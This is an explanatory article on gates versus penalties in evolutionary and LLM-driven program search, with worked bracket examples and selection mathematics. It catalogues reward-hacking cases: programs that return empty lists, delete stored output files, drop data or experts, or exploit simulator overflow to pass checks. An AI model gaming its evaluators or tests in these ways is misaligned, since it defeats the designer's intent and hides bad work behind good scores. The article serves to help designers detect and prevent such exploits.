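# Hard constraints and soft penalties in evolutionary search

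## Scores, constraints, gates and penalties

Evolutionary search is a family of optimisation methods loosely modelled on natural selection. A computer holds a collection of proposed solutions, called candidates, measures how good each one is, keeps the better ones and alters them to make new ones. Engineers use it when nobody can derive the best answer directly but a program can measure how good a given answer is. The score, or fitness, is the number the search uses to compare candidates. Higher is better, so a designer who wants to minimise something, such as cost, can put a minus sign in front of it.

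Most design problems also have requirements that the designer wants every accepted solution to meet. For example, a part has to fit its housing, and a timetable cannot put one teacher in two rooms at once. The designer can build a requirement into the search as a gate or a penalty. A gate, or hard constraint, makes any candidate that breaks the requirement ineligible, whatever its score. A penalty, or soft constraint, leaves the candidate eligible but lowers its score. This choice can change which solution the search ends on.

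### One generation of the search

Suppose a designer wants a steel bracket to hold a pump against a wall. Each candidate is a list of six numbers giving the thicknesses, widths and lengths of the bracket's parts. The search starts with a population of, say, a hundred such lists drawn at random.

The evaluator, here a structural simulation, takes each list and returns its score, which is the load in kilonewtons that the bracket holds before it bends. The search then keeps the twenty highest-scoring brackets and drops the other eighty (selection). It refills the population by making a small random change to a survivor's thickness (mutation) or by combining numbers from two survivors (crossover). The evaluator then scores the new hundred to start the next generation.

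Real algorithms differ in most of these details. Some, for example, let a few weak candidates survive to keep the population varied. But in all of them, the designer's purpose affects selection only through the evaluator's output. If a bracket that no workshop could make gets the top score, it becomes a parent, and soon much of the population resembles it.

### When a language model writes the variations

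Small random changes work well for lists of numbers but poorly for computer programs, because most such changes to source code break it. In program evolution, where the candidates are programs, a large language model writes the variations instead.

Romera-Paredes, Barekatain and colleagues introduced FunSearch, a Google DeepMind system, in *Mathematical discoveries from program search with large language models*. The user supplies a function that scores solutions and a starting program, which can be trivial. In each round, the system draws two earlier programs from a database, favouring high scorers, sorts them by score, and uses them to prompt the model for the next version. It runs the new program on a set of inputs, combines the results into one score, and stores the program if it is correct. It discards programs that exceed their time or memory limit or produce an invalid output. The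 published results took on the order of a million samples from the model.

*AlphaEvolve* (Novikov, Vũ and colleagues, 2025) describes a successor to FunSearch that can evolve whole files of several hundred lines, while FunSearch evolved a single function of up to 10 or 20. AlphaEvolve needs thousands of samples where FunSearch needed millions, but evaluating one candidate can take far more compute, on the order of 100 compute-hours. Its central loop is six lines of code that sample a parent program and some others as inspiration, build a prompt, get an edit from the model, apply it, run the evaluator and add the result to the database. None of these lines tests whether the new program is valid, which is left to the evaluator and the database. In the workflow that *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026) describes, only top-ranked correct programs go back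 into the database.

Other groups have since built similar open-source systems, and *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025) lists OpenEvolve among them. Ishibashi, Yano and Oyamada (2026), in *Effective Harness Engineering for Algorithm Discovery with Coding Agents*, call OpenEvolve an unofficial reimplementation of AlphaEvolve and describe a cycle common to both: choose parents, build the prompt, call the model, evaluate, and store. A run repeats this cycle hundreds to thousands of times.

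With a language model, the designer can also state a requirement in the prompt, which random mutation doesn't allow. When Novikov and colleagues searched for faster ways to multiply matrices, they wanted exact solutions. Their evaluator rounded every entry to the nearest integer or half-integer, and their prompt asked the model in plain English for solutions close to whole numbers. Such a request changes which candidates the model proposes but not how the search then compares them, and gates and penalties act on that comparison.

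### The two treatments as formulas

The designer wants one fitter to be able to lift the bracket into place, so its mass must be at most 10 kg. This is a constraint, a condition that a program can test. The violation, v(x), is the amount by which candidate x breaks the constraint, so it is 0 for a 9.5 kg bracket and 2 for a 12 kg bracket. A candidate is valid, or feasible, if its violation is zero on every constraint.

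Writing s(x) for the score, the gate turns the search into this problem:

maximise s(x) over those x with v(x) = 0

and the penalty turns it into this one:

maximise s(x) − w·v(x) over all x

where w, the penalty weight, is the score subtracted per unit of violation. Here are three brackets under both treatments, with w set at 5 kilonewtons per kilogram.

| Bracket | Mass (kg) | Load held, s | Violation, v | Under the gate | Penalised score |
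|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 9.5 | 40 | 0 | eligible | 40 |
| B | 12 | 52 | 2 | ineligible | 42 |
| C | 15 | 60 | 5 | ineligible | 35 |

The gate selects A. Under the penalty, C loses because it is far overweight, but B wins by two points. With a penalty weight of 10 instead of 5, B's score would fall to 32 and A would win here too. Whether B's win is a mistake depends on what the designer meant by the 5. If an extra kilogram is about as bad as losing 5 kilonewtons, B is the right answer and the gate would have wrongly rejected it. But if 10 kg is the legal limit for a one-person lift, B is unacceptable whatever load it carries.

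With several constraints, the violations need a common scale, because 2 kg and 2 mm cannot be added. The usual method, described by Rahimi, Gandomi and colleagues (2022) in *A Review on Constraint Handling Techniques for Population-based Algorithms*, is to normalise each constraint, compute each violation, sum the violations, and multiply the sum by a penalty parameter. In their notation, w is the violation itself, and they add the penalty to the objective because they are minimising. They also count the "death penalty", the field's name for discarding every invalid candidate, among the penalty functions, although it works as a gate.

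A gate can be very short in code. One of FunSearch's problems was to find large cap sets, which are sets of points on a grid three positions wide in every dimension, with no three points on a line. Its scoring function returns the size of the set if it meets that condition and otherwise returns None, Python's marker for "no value". An invalid set therefore gets no score, however large it is.

Other systems mark failure with a very low score. Google Cloud's *Evaluator implementation patterns*, part of the AlphaEvolve user manual, suggests −10,000 or −100,000 for programs that fail the initial safety tests, and Google Cloud's *Logical architecture of an evaluation harness for AlphaEvolve* gives −1e12 (minus one trillion) as an example. Unless the system handles failures separately, such a score works as a gate only if every valid candidate scores above it. One scoring rule in the user manual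 is the negative of the program's running time in milliseconds, so a correct program that takes twelve seconds scores −12,000, which is worse than a failed program at −10,000.

### Requirement, constraint and check

The bracket example involves a requirement, a constraint and a check, and people often call all three "constraints". The requirement is what the designer wants, which is for one fitter to be able to lift the bracket into place. The constraint is the testable condition that stands in for the requirement, in this case a mass of at most 10 kg. The check is the code that decides whether a candidate meets that condition. It might multiply the volume of each part by the density of steel and add up the results.

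An unsuitable candidate can pass because the constraint doesn't fully capture the requirement, or because the code doesn't correctly check the constraint. A bracket three metres long that weighs 9.8 kg satisfies the constraint, but no single fitter could manoeuvre it up a ladder. Better programming would not close this gap between the requirement and the constraint. Now suppose the search proposes a part with a thickness of minus 4 mm. The function computes a negative volume for that part, subtracts its weight from the total, and passes a bracket that breaks the constraint. The fault here is in the code, since the designer stated the constraint correctly.

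In pure mathematics, the gap between what is wanted and what the code checks can be very small. A cap set is whatever satisfies the no-three-on-a-line condition, and FunSearch's code tests that condition directly. But even a clean mathematical problem can have a bad check. Ishibashi and colleagues ran searches on circle packing, where the task is to place 26 non-overlapping circles inside a square of side 1 so that the sum of their radii is as large as possible. Their best valid result was 2.63599. With the more capable of their two models and no step for detecting exploits, the best recorded score exceeded 10^10. No circle inside that square can have a radius above one half, so 26 of them cannot total more than 13. The fault must therefore lie in the code that measured the packings, or in what the evolved programs could do to that code. They ran each configuration only twice, which is enough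 to show that this can happen but is weak evidence of how often it does.

A gate enforces a requirement only as far as its check matches that requirement. Making the mass limit a gate would stop the search from accepting excess mass in exchange for a higher load, but it would not exclude the part with negative thickness, which passes the check. A penalty can fail in the same way. It can also fail when the check is perfect, because breaking the requirement may add more to the score than the penalty deducts.

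### Reward hacking

Reward hacking means raising a candidate's measured score in a way that defeats the purpose of the task. The result is a degenerate solution, a candidate that scores very well but does not do the job.

Later writers on evolutionary search take the term "reward hacking" from *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016), though the phrase may well be older. The paper lists reward hacking as one of five research problems about accidents in machine learning. It occurs when the objective that the designer wrote down has an easy solution that "formally maximizes it but perverts the spirit of the designer's intent". For example, a cleaning robot whose reward depends on an environment free of messes might switch off its own vision so that it finds none. The paper presents reward hacking as a generalisation of wireheading, an older name for an agent stimulating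 its own reward signal directly.

Lehman (2019), in *Evolutionary Computation and AI Safety*, applied the definition to fitness functions and wrote that most people who work with evolutionary algorithms had already seen the phenomenon themselves. He also distinguished it from negative side effects, where the system achieves the goal but causes damage on the way. Bracket B is closer to a side effect, because it holds the pump very well but is too heavy to install. The bracket with the negative thickness is a clear case of reward hacking, since nobody could build it.

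"Specification gaming" is a near-synonym from the same safety literature. It was in use by 2020, when *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* cited *Specification gaming: the flip side of AI ingenuity*. The newer phrase refers to what the designer specified, so it suits a search that has a score but no "reward" in the sense used in reinforcement learning (training by trial, error and reward). Ishibashi and colleagues call the version in program evolution "evaluation hacking" and cite Amodei and colleagues for it.

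### Scoring down or ruling out

Google Cloud's manual for AlphaEvolve gives conflicting advice on how to treat a requirement. *Quantify the optimization target* tells users to keep correctness and feasibility as a hard gate, so that a wrong program gets a failure score however fast or cheap it is, and calls this the primary defence against gaming the metric. The page on evaluator patterns recommends soft penalties even for hard system constraints, scaled by how close a candidate comes to being valid. Its rationale is that a program that passes four tests out of five is probably nearer to a correct program than one that passes none, and a score of 0.8 preserves that difference, whereas returning None for both would erase it.

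Google Cloud's *Reward hacking prevention* gives the penalty formula as Score − w*Penalty and warns that AlphaEvolve may ignore the constraint because doing so yields a higher total. It suggests raising the weight substantially. If the behaviour persists, it suggests adding to the problem description that solutions violating the constraint are invalid regardless of score. This addition asks the language model to respect the constraint but doesn't change the formula.

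The design described on the harness's architecture page partly reconciles the two positions. Google Cloud gives programs partial credit for the functional tests they pass, but measures a program's performance only once it has proved correct.

Both worries apply to the bracket. A hundred random brackets may not include a single one under 10 kg. A gate would then reject them all and leave selection with nothing to compare, while a penalty would still rank an 11 kg bracket above a 30 kg one and give the search a direction. But two hundred generations later, the same penalty may let B win. When does a penalty fail to keep out candidates that a gate would reject, and what does the search lose by rejecting them?

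## How a search comes to break a penalised requirement

A penalty fails once the search finds a single candidate that gains more by breaking the requirement than it loses to the penalty. Selection then copies that candidate like any other high scorer.

### The penalty as a price

Suppose the best valid candidate in a search scores 100. One of its variations breaks the requirement by 2 units and scores 130 before the penalty. With a penalty weight w of 10, the penalty is 20, so the invalid candidate scores 110 and wins. With w at 20, the penalty is 40, so it scores 90 and loses.

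In general, an invalid candidate x beats a valid candidate y whenever

s(x) − s(y) > w·v(x)

Dividing both sides by the violation v(x) shows that breaking the requirement raises the penalised score whenever the score gained per unit of violation exceeds w. The candidate above gained 30 points for 2 units of violation, or 15 per unit, so it wins only when w is below 15.

With w still at 20, the search later produces a candidate that also breaks the requirement by 2 units but gains 60 points. It scores 160 before the penalty and 120 after it, so it beats the valid candidate, which scores 100. The weight worked earlier only because no candidate had yet gained more than 20 points per unit of violation. To keep out every invalid candidate, the weight must exceed the most points per unit of violation that any possible candidate could gain over the best valid one, and a designer rarely knows that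 figure before running the search.

The size of the penalty also determines how far past the limit the winner goes. In the bracket example, B gained 6 kilonewtons over A for each excess kilogram, and the penalty was 5 per kilogram. Bracket C holds another 8 kilonewtons for another 3 kg, which is only about 2.7 per kilogram, so it scores lower than B. The search therefore tends to settle where another kilogram would add less to the score than the penalty would subtract.

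### How a search finds a rare violation that pays

Violations that gain more score than the penalty removes may be very rare. Suppose they make up only one variation in 10,000. The chance that n draws include at least one is then 1 − 0.9999ⁿ, which is about 1% for 100 draws, about 63% for 10,000 and over 99% for 50,000. An engineer who looks through a hundred candidates before launching the search will almost certainly see nothing wrong with the penalty. At the same rate, the million or so samples that FunSearch used would include about a hundred such violations.

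This calculation assumes that every draw has the same chance of a hit, which suits independent sampling better than evolution, where each variation starts from a survivor. In the bracket search, the chance would probably rise over the generations. The first random brackets weigh anything from 5 to 30 kg, but thicker steel holds more, so after fifty generations the best valid brackets will tend to weigh just under 10 kg. A small mutation can then take a bracket from 9.9 kg to 10.1 kg. The penalty for that is half a kilonewton, so the heavier bracket scores higher if its strength rises by more than that.

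The chance can also be lower than calculated. If a violation that raises the score despite the penalty needs three separate changes, and the first two lower the score, selection will usually remove the intermediate versions before the third change occurs.

### From one copy to the whole population

How quickly an invalid winner spreads depends on how the algorithm chooses parents. *Untangling the Effects of Down-Sampling and Selection in Genetic Programming* (2023) describes tournament selection as the standard strategy in evolutionary computation. The algorithm draws a few candidates at random, makes the best of them a parent, and repeats this until it has enough parents. The number drawn is called the tournament size, and a larger one makes selection stronger. Only the order of the scores matters, so a score of 100 loses to 100.01 just as it loses to 110. A penalty that cancels nearly all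 of the gain from breaking a requirement therefore doesn't change which candidate wins.

In *A Comparative Analysis of Selection Schemes Used in Genetic Algorithms*, Goldberg and Deb worked out how long selection takes to fill a population with copies of its best member. Rudolph, who credits them with the idea, calls this the takeover time and defines it as the expected number of rounds of selection needed, starting from a single copy.

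The derivation is short. Let Q be the share of the population that is not the best candidate. A tournament of size s produces some other parent only if all s of the candidates drawn come from that share, which happens with probability Qˢ. The share therefore goes from Q to Qˢ in one generation, and then to that number to the power s in the next. Starting with one copy of the best in a population of n, and asking when only one other candidate is left, gives approximately

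t* = (ln n + ln ln n) / ln s

For a population of 1,000 and tournaments of two, this is (6.91 + 1.93) / 0.693, or about 13 generations. With tournaments of four, it is between six and seven. Most of the visible change comes late. With tournaments of two, the invalid candidate makes up about 3% of the population after five generations and about 64% after ten.

The formula describes selection alone. Goldberg and Deb warn that a real genetic algorithm, which also has to build good candidates by recombining parts, does not converge on the best possible solution in this time. The first copy can also disappear by chance unless the algorithm always carries its best candidate forward. A thousand tournaments of two make 2,000 random draws, and the chance that none of them picks the single copy is about 13.5%.

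The size of the winning margin does matter under an older method, proportionate selection, because each candidate's chance of becoming a parent is proportional to its score. By Goldberg and Deb's equations, the ratio of the winner's copies to all other candidates is multiplied each generation by the ratio of their scores. If an invalid candidate scores 110 and the valid ones score 100, it would need about 145 generations to spread from one copy in a population of 1,000 to 999 copies. If it scores 101, it would need nearly 1,400. So a penalty weight that is slightly too low may do little harm in a short run with proportionate selection, whereas with tournaments the same weight fails within a couple of dozen generations of the first violation whose gain exceeds its penalty.

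Most program evolution systems keep a database of programs instead of replacing a whole generation at once, so these equations do not fit them neatly, but a similar spread occurs. Oved, Pony and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Evolutionary Search Strategies Should be Compared by Tokens*, replayed 600 logged runs on five tasks. On one task, scheduling database transactions, the best program scored five times the baseline by placing only 3 of the 300 transactions. In the worst run, the 69 highest-ranking distinct programs all used the same exploit, and more than a third of all candidates had its score. The scorer did not check that the schedule was complete, so no penalty was involved. But selection works on the final score, so a violation that adds more to the score than its penalty subtracts could fill a database in the same way.

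### Why the shape of the penalty matters

So far the penalty has grown in proportion to the violation. Designers also use other shapes, some of which fail in ways that a quick test will not reveal. The table below compares four penalties that each subtract 40 points for a violation of 2 units. The best valid candidate scores 100, and every unit of violation adds 15 points before the penalty.

| Penalty | Violation of 0.4 | Violation of 2 | Violation of 12 |
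|---|---|---|---|
| None | 106 | 130 | 280 |
| Proportional: 20 per unit | 98 | 90 | 40 |
| Flat fine: 40 for any violation | 66 | 90 | 240 |
| Capped: 20 per unit, at most 100 | 98 | 90 | 180 |
| Squared: 10 × violation² | 104.4 | 90 | −1,160 |

A designer who tried only the middle candidate would conclude that all four penalties work. The proportional penalty does keep out all three candidates, because each unit of violation gains 15 points and loses 20. The flat fine keeps out the small violations but not the large one. Once a candidate has lost the 40 points, violating the requirement further brings no extra penalty, so selection favours whichever candidate gains the most from breaking it, however large the violation.

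The capped penalty behaves like the proportional one up to 5 units and like a flat penalty of 100 beyond that. It stops deterring violations at just under 7 units, where the gain exceeds the cap. A programmer may introduce a cap without meaning to weaken the requirement, for instance by clipping the penalty to keep the scores within a fixed range.

The squared penalty has the opposite weakness. It is very large for large violations but almost zero for very small ones, so the winner ends up slightly over the limit. With these numbers, a violation of 0.75 units gives the best score after the penalty.

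Even a penalty proportional to the size of the violation can become too small as the search improves. Suppose that breaking the requirement by 2 units raises any candidate's score by 30%, and that the designer, tuning on early scores, set the penalty at 20 points per unit. When good candidates score 100, the violation adds 30 points and the penalty subtracts 40, so the total falls. When good candidates score 1,000, the same violation adds 300 points, and the penalty is still only 40. This happens only where the gain grows with the score. If the violation always added 30 points, the penalty would remain large enough.

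One remedy is to make the penalty a fraction of the score. *Lark* (2025) does this in an evolutionary search over strategies written by language models, penalising those that exceed a target length. The search multiplies their scores by 1 − λr, where r is the fraction by which a strategy exceeds the target and λ is a coefficient between 0 and 1. With λ at 0.5, a strategy that is 20% too long loses 10% of its score, whether that score is 100 or 1,000.

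Such a penalty scales with the scores, but an overrun still improves the final score if it raises the unpenalised score by more than about 11%. In the paper, this is deliberate, because a hard limit might exclude good but wordy strategies. The formula also needs positive scores. If the score is a quantity to be minimised with a minus sign in front, taking 10% off turns −100 into −90, so the penalty raises the score.

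### Raising the price

Google Cloud lists three reward-hacking risks in its guide, including that AlphaEvolve may ignore a penalised constraint. It gives no figures on how often this happens, so users can conclude little more than that the failure is plausible enough to plan for. Another risk arises when the score is a weighted sum of sub-scores, because the search may increase one sub-score and neglect the rest. The arithmetic is the same in both cases, since a penalty is a sub-score with a negative weight.

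For the weighted sum, Google Cloud advises lowering the weight of the sub-score that dominates, and says users may need two or three trial runs to calibrate the weights. Trial runs are useful for catching common violations but much less reliable for rare ones. Three trial runs of 500 candidates each would turn up a one-in-10,000 violation only about 14% of the time, and the full search may be far longer.

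Raising a penalty's weight also affects only the violations that the evaluator measures. Liu, Mou and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society* using a set of simulated institutions, 32 of which reproduced real regulations as they stood before lawmakers closed known loopholes. They trained a language model by reinforcement learning to earn points under each set of rules and counted how many of the historical loopholes it rediscovered. They then multiplied all the point deductions by factors from 0 to 20. Larger deductions delayed the discovery of the first loophole, but the share of loopholes found stayed roughly the same, even at 20 times the original deductions.

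For example, one strategy in the airline-ticket simulation saves money by booking a cheap connecting flight and skipping the last leg. It avoids deductions by including instructions to bring only hand luggage and keep frequent-flyer accounts out of the booking. A plan that triggers no deduction gets the same score at any penalty weight. This experiment used reinforcement learning rather than evolution, so the exact numbers may not carry over. But the limitation comes from the penalty formula, w × v(x), which gives zero whenever the evaluator records no violation.

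### Sampling many candidates without evolution

Much of this mechanism also works without evolution. The simplest alternative, best-of-n, draws many candidates independently, scores them all and keeps the best. The earlier calculation about rare violations applies here too. If one draw in 10,000 is a violation that outscores the valid candidates despite its penalty, the best of 100 draws will almost always be valid, but the best of 10,000 will more often than not be invalid.

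Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, analyse this effect for language-model answers that a second model scores. They compare it to the winner's curse in auctions, where the highest bidder is often the one who most overestimated the item's value. Similarly, the highest-scoring answer is likely to be one whose score overstates its quality, and this becomes more likely as the number of answers, n, grows.

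They prove that, under certain conditions on the distribution of scores, the true quality of the selected answer changes direction at most once as n grows. Quality can therefore rise throughout, fall throughout, fall and then rise, or rise and then fall. They call the last pattern reward hacking. The theorem alone does not determine which pattern a given task will follow.

An evolutionary search can build on a violation that raises the score despite the penalty. The violating candidate becomes a parent, and later variations can enlarge the gain or reduce the measured violation. Independent sampling has no such inheritance, so a violation on one draw has no influence on the next. Inheritance should matter most for exploits that take several steps, provided that each step raises the score.

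The direct evidence on whether evolution finds more exploits is mixed. Liu and colleagues ran best-of-n and an evolutionary method with the same budget of 60 strategies per simulation. On the historical regulations, best-of-n rediscovered 53.75% of the loopholes and evolution 53.44%. Evolution did better on a set of invented regulations with planted loopholes (52% against 44%), but slightly worse when the researchers rewrote the same regulations as fiction (59% against 61%). Sixty strategies is a very small budget for an evolutionary search, so inheritance had little time to affect the results.

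The runs that Oved and colleagues studied were much longer, at 200 iterations each. On transaction scheduling, one evolutionary method appeared to beat independent sampling by a factor of five, but the factor fell to 1.02 after they removed the exploits. The size of the original gap suggests that the independent samples had not found the exploit. However, the exploit was the best program in only 3 of 120 evolutionary runs, and it did not appear among the winners when they repeated the task with a different language model. Three cases are too few to show that evolution was responsible.

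Even a rare exploit matters if the user launches many runs and keeps the best result. At a rate of 3 in 120, a batch of 40 runs has about a 64% chance of containing at least one. Most evolutionary studies work this way. *Evolution or Illusion?* (2026), from the same group, describes how researchers split their budget between the number of independent runs and the length of each, then keep the best result. The paper finds that the best split varies with the task, the search method and the budget, and that runs are often longer than they need to be. Shorter runs would not necessarily reduce the risk from a flawed penalty if the user spends the saved budget on more runs.

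It is also unclear how much more evolution generally raises the score than independent sampling does. One evolutionary proposal uses roughly six times as many tokens (the units of text a model processes) as one independent sample, because its prompt includes earlier programs. When Oved and colleagues gave both methods equal numbers of tokens, evolution's results were better by 5% or less in 12 of 15 comparisons. In the other three, all on a geometry problem, they were better by 23 to 28%. Evolution's margins on the scheduling and networking tasks were larger with another model.

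In some tasks, however, evolution gets much further. *Discovering Reinforcement Learning Interfaces with Large Language Models* (2026) describes a search for what a learning agent should observe and be rewarded for. On one set of grid-world tasks, the evolved design succeeded 97% of the time, while 30 independent samples averaged 2.1%. Even the best of the 30 fell far short of the evolved design on all four tasks tested. Thirty is a small sample, but a search that can reach designs this far from the model's first attempts can presumably reach violations just as far away.

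### Goodhart's law and hackable proxies

People often summarise this kind of failure as Goodhart's law. Liu and colleagues give the usual wording, that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. The law is attributed to a 1975 paper by the economist Charles Goodhart on British monetary policy. In a penalised search, the measure is the total s(x) − w·v(x), and selection makes it the target.

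The law is a useful general warning, and it applies well beyond evolution. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026), for example, treats reward hacking in best-of-n sampling as a case of it. But the law doesn't predict when a measure will fail or how badly. It can also lead people to suspect poor measurement when the fault is elsewhere. Bracket B would still win if the simulation measured load and mass perfectly, because the error is in the exchange rate between them.

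A more precise account comes from Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*. They work in reinforcement learning, where a policy is a rule for choosing actions, and they compare a true reward function with a proxy that stands in for it. The two are hackable, relative to a set of policies, if the set contains policies π and π′ for which

J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′)

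J₁ and J₂ are the expected total rewards under the two reward functions. The true reward and the proxy rank the two policies in opposite order.

Replacing "policy" with "candidate" in the definition of hackability gives a test for penalties. Suppose the designer prefers any valid candidate to any invalid one. At w = 10, the invalid candidate has a penalised score of 110 and the valid one has 100, so the score is hackable. At w = 20, the score ranks this pair correctly, but it becomes hackable once the set includes the later candidate, which scores 120. Whether a penalty formula is safe therefore depends on which candidates the search can reach.

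Skalse and colleagues use the example of a cleaning robot to show that changing one value can make an unhackable proxy hackable. The robot cleans three rooms, worth 1, 1.5 and 2 to the owner, and the proxy counts clean rooms. This proxy is unhackable because cleaning more rooms is always worth more. If the third room is worth 3 instead of 2, cleaning it alone is better than cleaning the other two, but the proxy ranks cleaning the other two higher. Similarly, a fixed penalty weight fails if the gain from a violation rises far enough.

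Skalse and colleagues' main theorem concerns the set of all stationary policies, which choose actions with probabilities that depend only on the current situation. Over this set, a proxy is unhackable only if it ranks every policy exactly as the true reward does or if one of the two reward functions treats all policies as equal. The theorem does not apply directly to a search over programs or brackets, because its proof depends on adjusting a policy's probabilities continuously and on the way expected rewards then add up. For finite sets of policies, they prove that a useful unhackable proxy always exists, but a designer cannot tell from this result whether a particular penalty is one.

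The definition also leaves out how likely a search is to encounter the misranked pair. Skalse and colleagues acknowledge that hackability is "far from a guarantee of hacking", and they suggest that future work weight misranked policies by the probability of encountering them. The calculations for rare draws and takeover times do this roughly for evolutionary search, but they depend on an assumed rate, such as one in 10,000, that is usually unknown.

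A later definition requires more than one misranked pair. In *Correlated Proxies* (2024), a proxy has to agree reasonably well with the true reward under some reference policy, such as ordinary human driving in a traffic simulation. It counts as hackable if the policy that maximises it does worse than the reference policy by the true reward. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) describes this as less strict than Skalse and colleagues' definition. For the bracket, a natural reference would be the design the workshop already makes. The proxy would then count as hackable if the search ended on a bracket too heavy to install, but not if it ended on one slightly worse than the best valid bracket.

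Skalse and colleagues conclude that preventing reward hacking in practice means limiting either the set of possible policies or the optimisation. In evolutionary search, a hard constraint limits the set and stopping early limits the optimisation. But a search that stops after 100 draws to avoid a one-in-10,000 violation will probably also miss a valid design that is equally rare.

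## Degenerate solutions on record and what went wrong in each

When a search ends on a degenerate solution, something in the evaluator allowed it to score well, and the right fix depends on what that was. A designer can usually find out by identifying the requirement the solution broke and then looking for the code that handles it.

Sometimes the evaluator has no code to check the violated requirement, because nobody wrote the requirement down. The designer then has to add it as a gate or a penalty. Sometimes the evaluator recorded the violation correctly and subtracted the penalty, but the candidate still won because the penalty was too small. The designer can then raise the weight or use a gate instead. Otherwise, the evaluator measured the wrong thing, and may have missed a violation or given bad work a high score. A gate that uses the same faulty measurement will let the candidate through,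 so the designer has to correct the measurement.

The bracket search could fail in all three ways. Nobody wrote down a limit that excludes the three-metre bracket, the penalty on bracket B is too small, and the code calculates the wrong mass for the bracket with negative thickness.

Lehman, Clune and colleagues published many of the best-known real cases in *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (2018). They asked for stories on the field's mailing lists, received 90 submissions and selected 32. The researchers who ran the experiments supplied the accounts and became co-authors.

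### Requirements that nobody wrote down

In 1994, Karl Sims evolved virtual creatures made of connected blocks, along with the networks that controlled their joints. He scored each creature on its average ground speed over ten simulated seconds, hoping they would evolve legs or snake-like movements to travel over land. Instead, the creatures grew tall and rigid and gained speed by falling over. Some somersaulted as they landed, which kept them moving longer. The evaluator measured speed correctly, but no rule required the creatures to propel themselves.

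Before simulating a creature, Sims's program already gave zero fitness to any that had too many parts or whose parts stayed stuck inside one another, but neither of these gates stopped tall creatures from earning fitness by falling over. A limit on starting height would have stopped this, but it would also have excluded any tall creature that could walk. Sims instead gave each creature time to fall and settle at the start of the simulation and rewarded only the movement after that, which removed the advantage of falling without ruling out any body shape.

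Christian Gagné and colleagues evolved a lens system that performed twice as well as two families of designs that an earlier paper had identified as probably optimal. It met every formal specification, but one of its lenses was more than 20 metres thick. A hard limit on thickness would have excluded the design and taken one line of code. Lehman and colleagues attribute such cases to knowledge that experts have but don't state. Nobody thought to forbid a 20-metre lens because no optical engineer would propose one.

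#### A sorting program that returned nothing

Software tests can have the same kind of gap. *The Evolution of Automated Software Repair* (Le Goues, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) looks back on GenProg, which evolves patches for C programs that fail their tests. A candidate patch scores higher the more tests it passes. When MIT Lincoln Laboratory tried GenProg on a faulty sorting program, the tests checked whether the output was in sorted order. GenProg made the program always return an empty list, which passed because it has no items out of order.

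A sorting program must also return the same items it received, and no test covered that. GenProg reports a patch as a repair only if it passes all the tests, so the tests were already a hard constraint. Making the existing test stricter about order would have changed nothing. The designers needed a separate test to compare the items in the output with those in the input.

Weimer (2013), in *Advances in Automated Program Repair and a Call to Arms*, describes an early case from GenProg, a program-repair tool he helped create. A small web server had a security hole in its handling of POST requests, which browsers use to send data. The researchers supplied five tests of the server's normal behaviour, such as fetching a page. GenProg closed the hole by removing the POST feature. When the researchers added a sixth test, GenProg produced a high-quality repair.

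#### Unused experts and missing data

Language models that write the variations can exploit the same kind of omission. *Let the Barbarians In* (Cheng, Liu and colleagues, 2025) tested three open-source program evolution systems on ten problems in computer systems research.

One of these problems concerned "mixture-of-experts" language models, which contain many sub-networks, called experts, and send each piece of text to only some of them. Some experts are busier than others, so the servers keep extra copies of those. The evolved program must determine how many copies of each expert to make and which graphics processor (GPU) should hold each copy.

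The score was the average of two measures, one for how evenly the program spread the work across GPUs and one for how fast it ran. Evenness was the average load per GPU divided by the load on the busiest GPU. It was 1 if every GPU handled the same number of tokens and 0.5 if the busiest handled twice the average.

One program achieved a very even load, and a high score for it, by giving zero weight to 97% of the experts, which left most of the model unused. Cheng and colleagues then added the missing requirement that every expert have at least one copy. This rule is easy to test, and as a hard constraint it would have excluded the program from the start.

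Another problem was to send data from one cloud region to several others as cheaply as possible. The researchers wanted the language model to improve only the function that chooses the routes, but they let it rewrite the whole file. One program cut the cost by 90% by failing to send some of the data. A gate that compared the data received at each destination with the data at the source would have rejected the program.

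The missing delivery check is easy to understand, because code outside the route-finding function normally sends everything. The evaluator doesn't need the check while the search can't change that code, but it does once the search can rewrite the file. On a different task, permission to rewrite the file also allowed a program to delete a memory limit.

In four of these cases, the winner did only part of the job. The sorting program dropped items, the load balancer dropped most of the experts, the transfer program dropped some of the data, and the scheduler that Oved and colleagues found placed only 3 of 300 transactions. When the score measures cost or errors in the work done, doing less work can raise it. A gate that checked for complete work, or a large enough penalty for incomplete work, would have stopped all four, but only if somebody had thought to ask for completeness.

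### Evaluators that measured the wrong thing

In 1997, Robert Feldt used evolution to design control software for the brakes that stop aircraft landing on a carrier. The aircraft hooks onto a cable attached to two drums, and the software stops it by adjusting the pressure on the drums. A good controller had to stop the aircraft quickly while putting little stress on the airframe, the hook, the cable and the pilot.

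Feldt expected good controllers to take many generations to evolve, but nearly perfect ones appeared almost immediately, even for heavy bombers. That seemed too easy, and when he found no bug in the evolutionary algorithm, he suspected the physics simulator. The controllers were creating forces too large for the simulator to store, and such numbers can roll over, as a four-digit mileage counter returns to 0000 after 9999. The simulator therefore sometimes recorded an enormous force as zero, which earned the controller a perfect score for low stress.

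Feldt's evaluator, unlike Sims's, included code for the requirement that the winners broke. A gate that rejected any landing above a maximum force would have used the same faulty value of zero and accepted the landing. Raising the penalty weight would have failed for the same reason. A gate that checked the pressure on the drums before the faulty calculation could have worked, but fixing the calculation was the more direct repair.

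Lehman and colleagues describe several more faults of this kind. For each one, the last column of the table gives a gate that would have stopped it.

| Task | What the evaluator recorded | What the candidate did | Requirement broken | Gate that would have stopped it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repair a program so that its output matches a stored file (GenProg) | A perfect match | Deleted the stored file | Produce the right output | The stored file must still exist |
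| Repair a program within a limit on processor time (GenProg) | No excessive use | Slept forever | Finish running | A limit on elapsed time |
| Find a low-energy arrangement of carbon atoms | Very low energy | Put all the atoms at the same point | Obey the laws of physics | A minimum distance between atoms |
| Swim fast in simulated water (Sims) | High speed | Twitched small body parts so quickly that calculation errors added energy | Swim by pushing against the water | No more energy than the joints supply |

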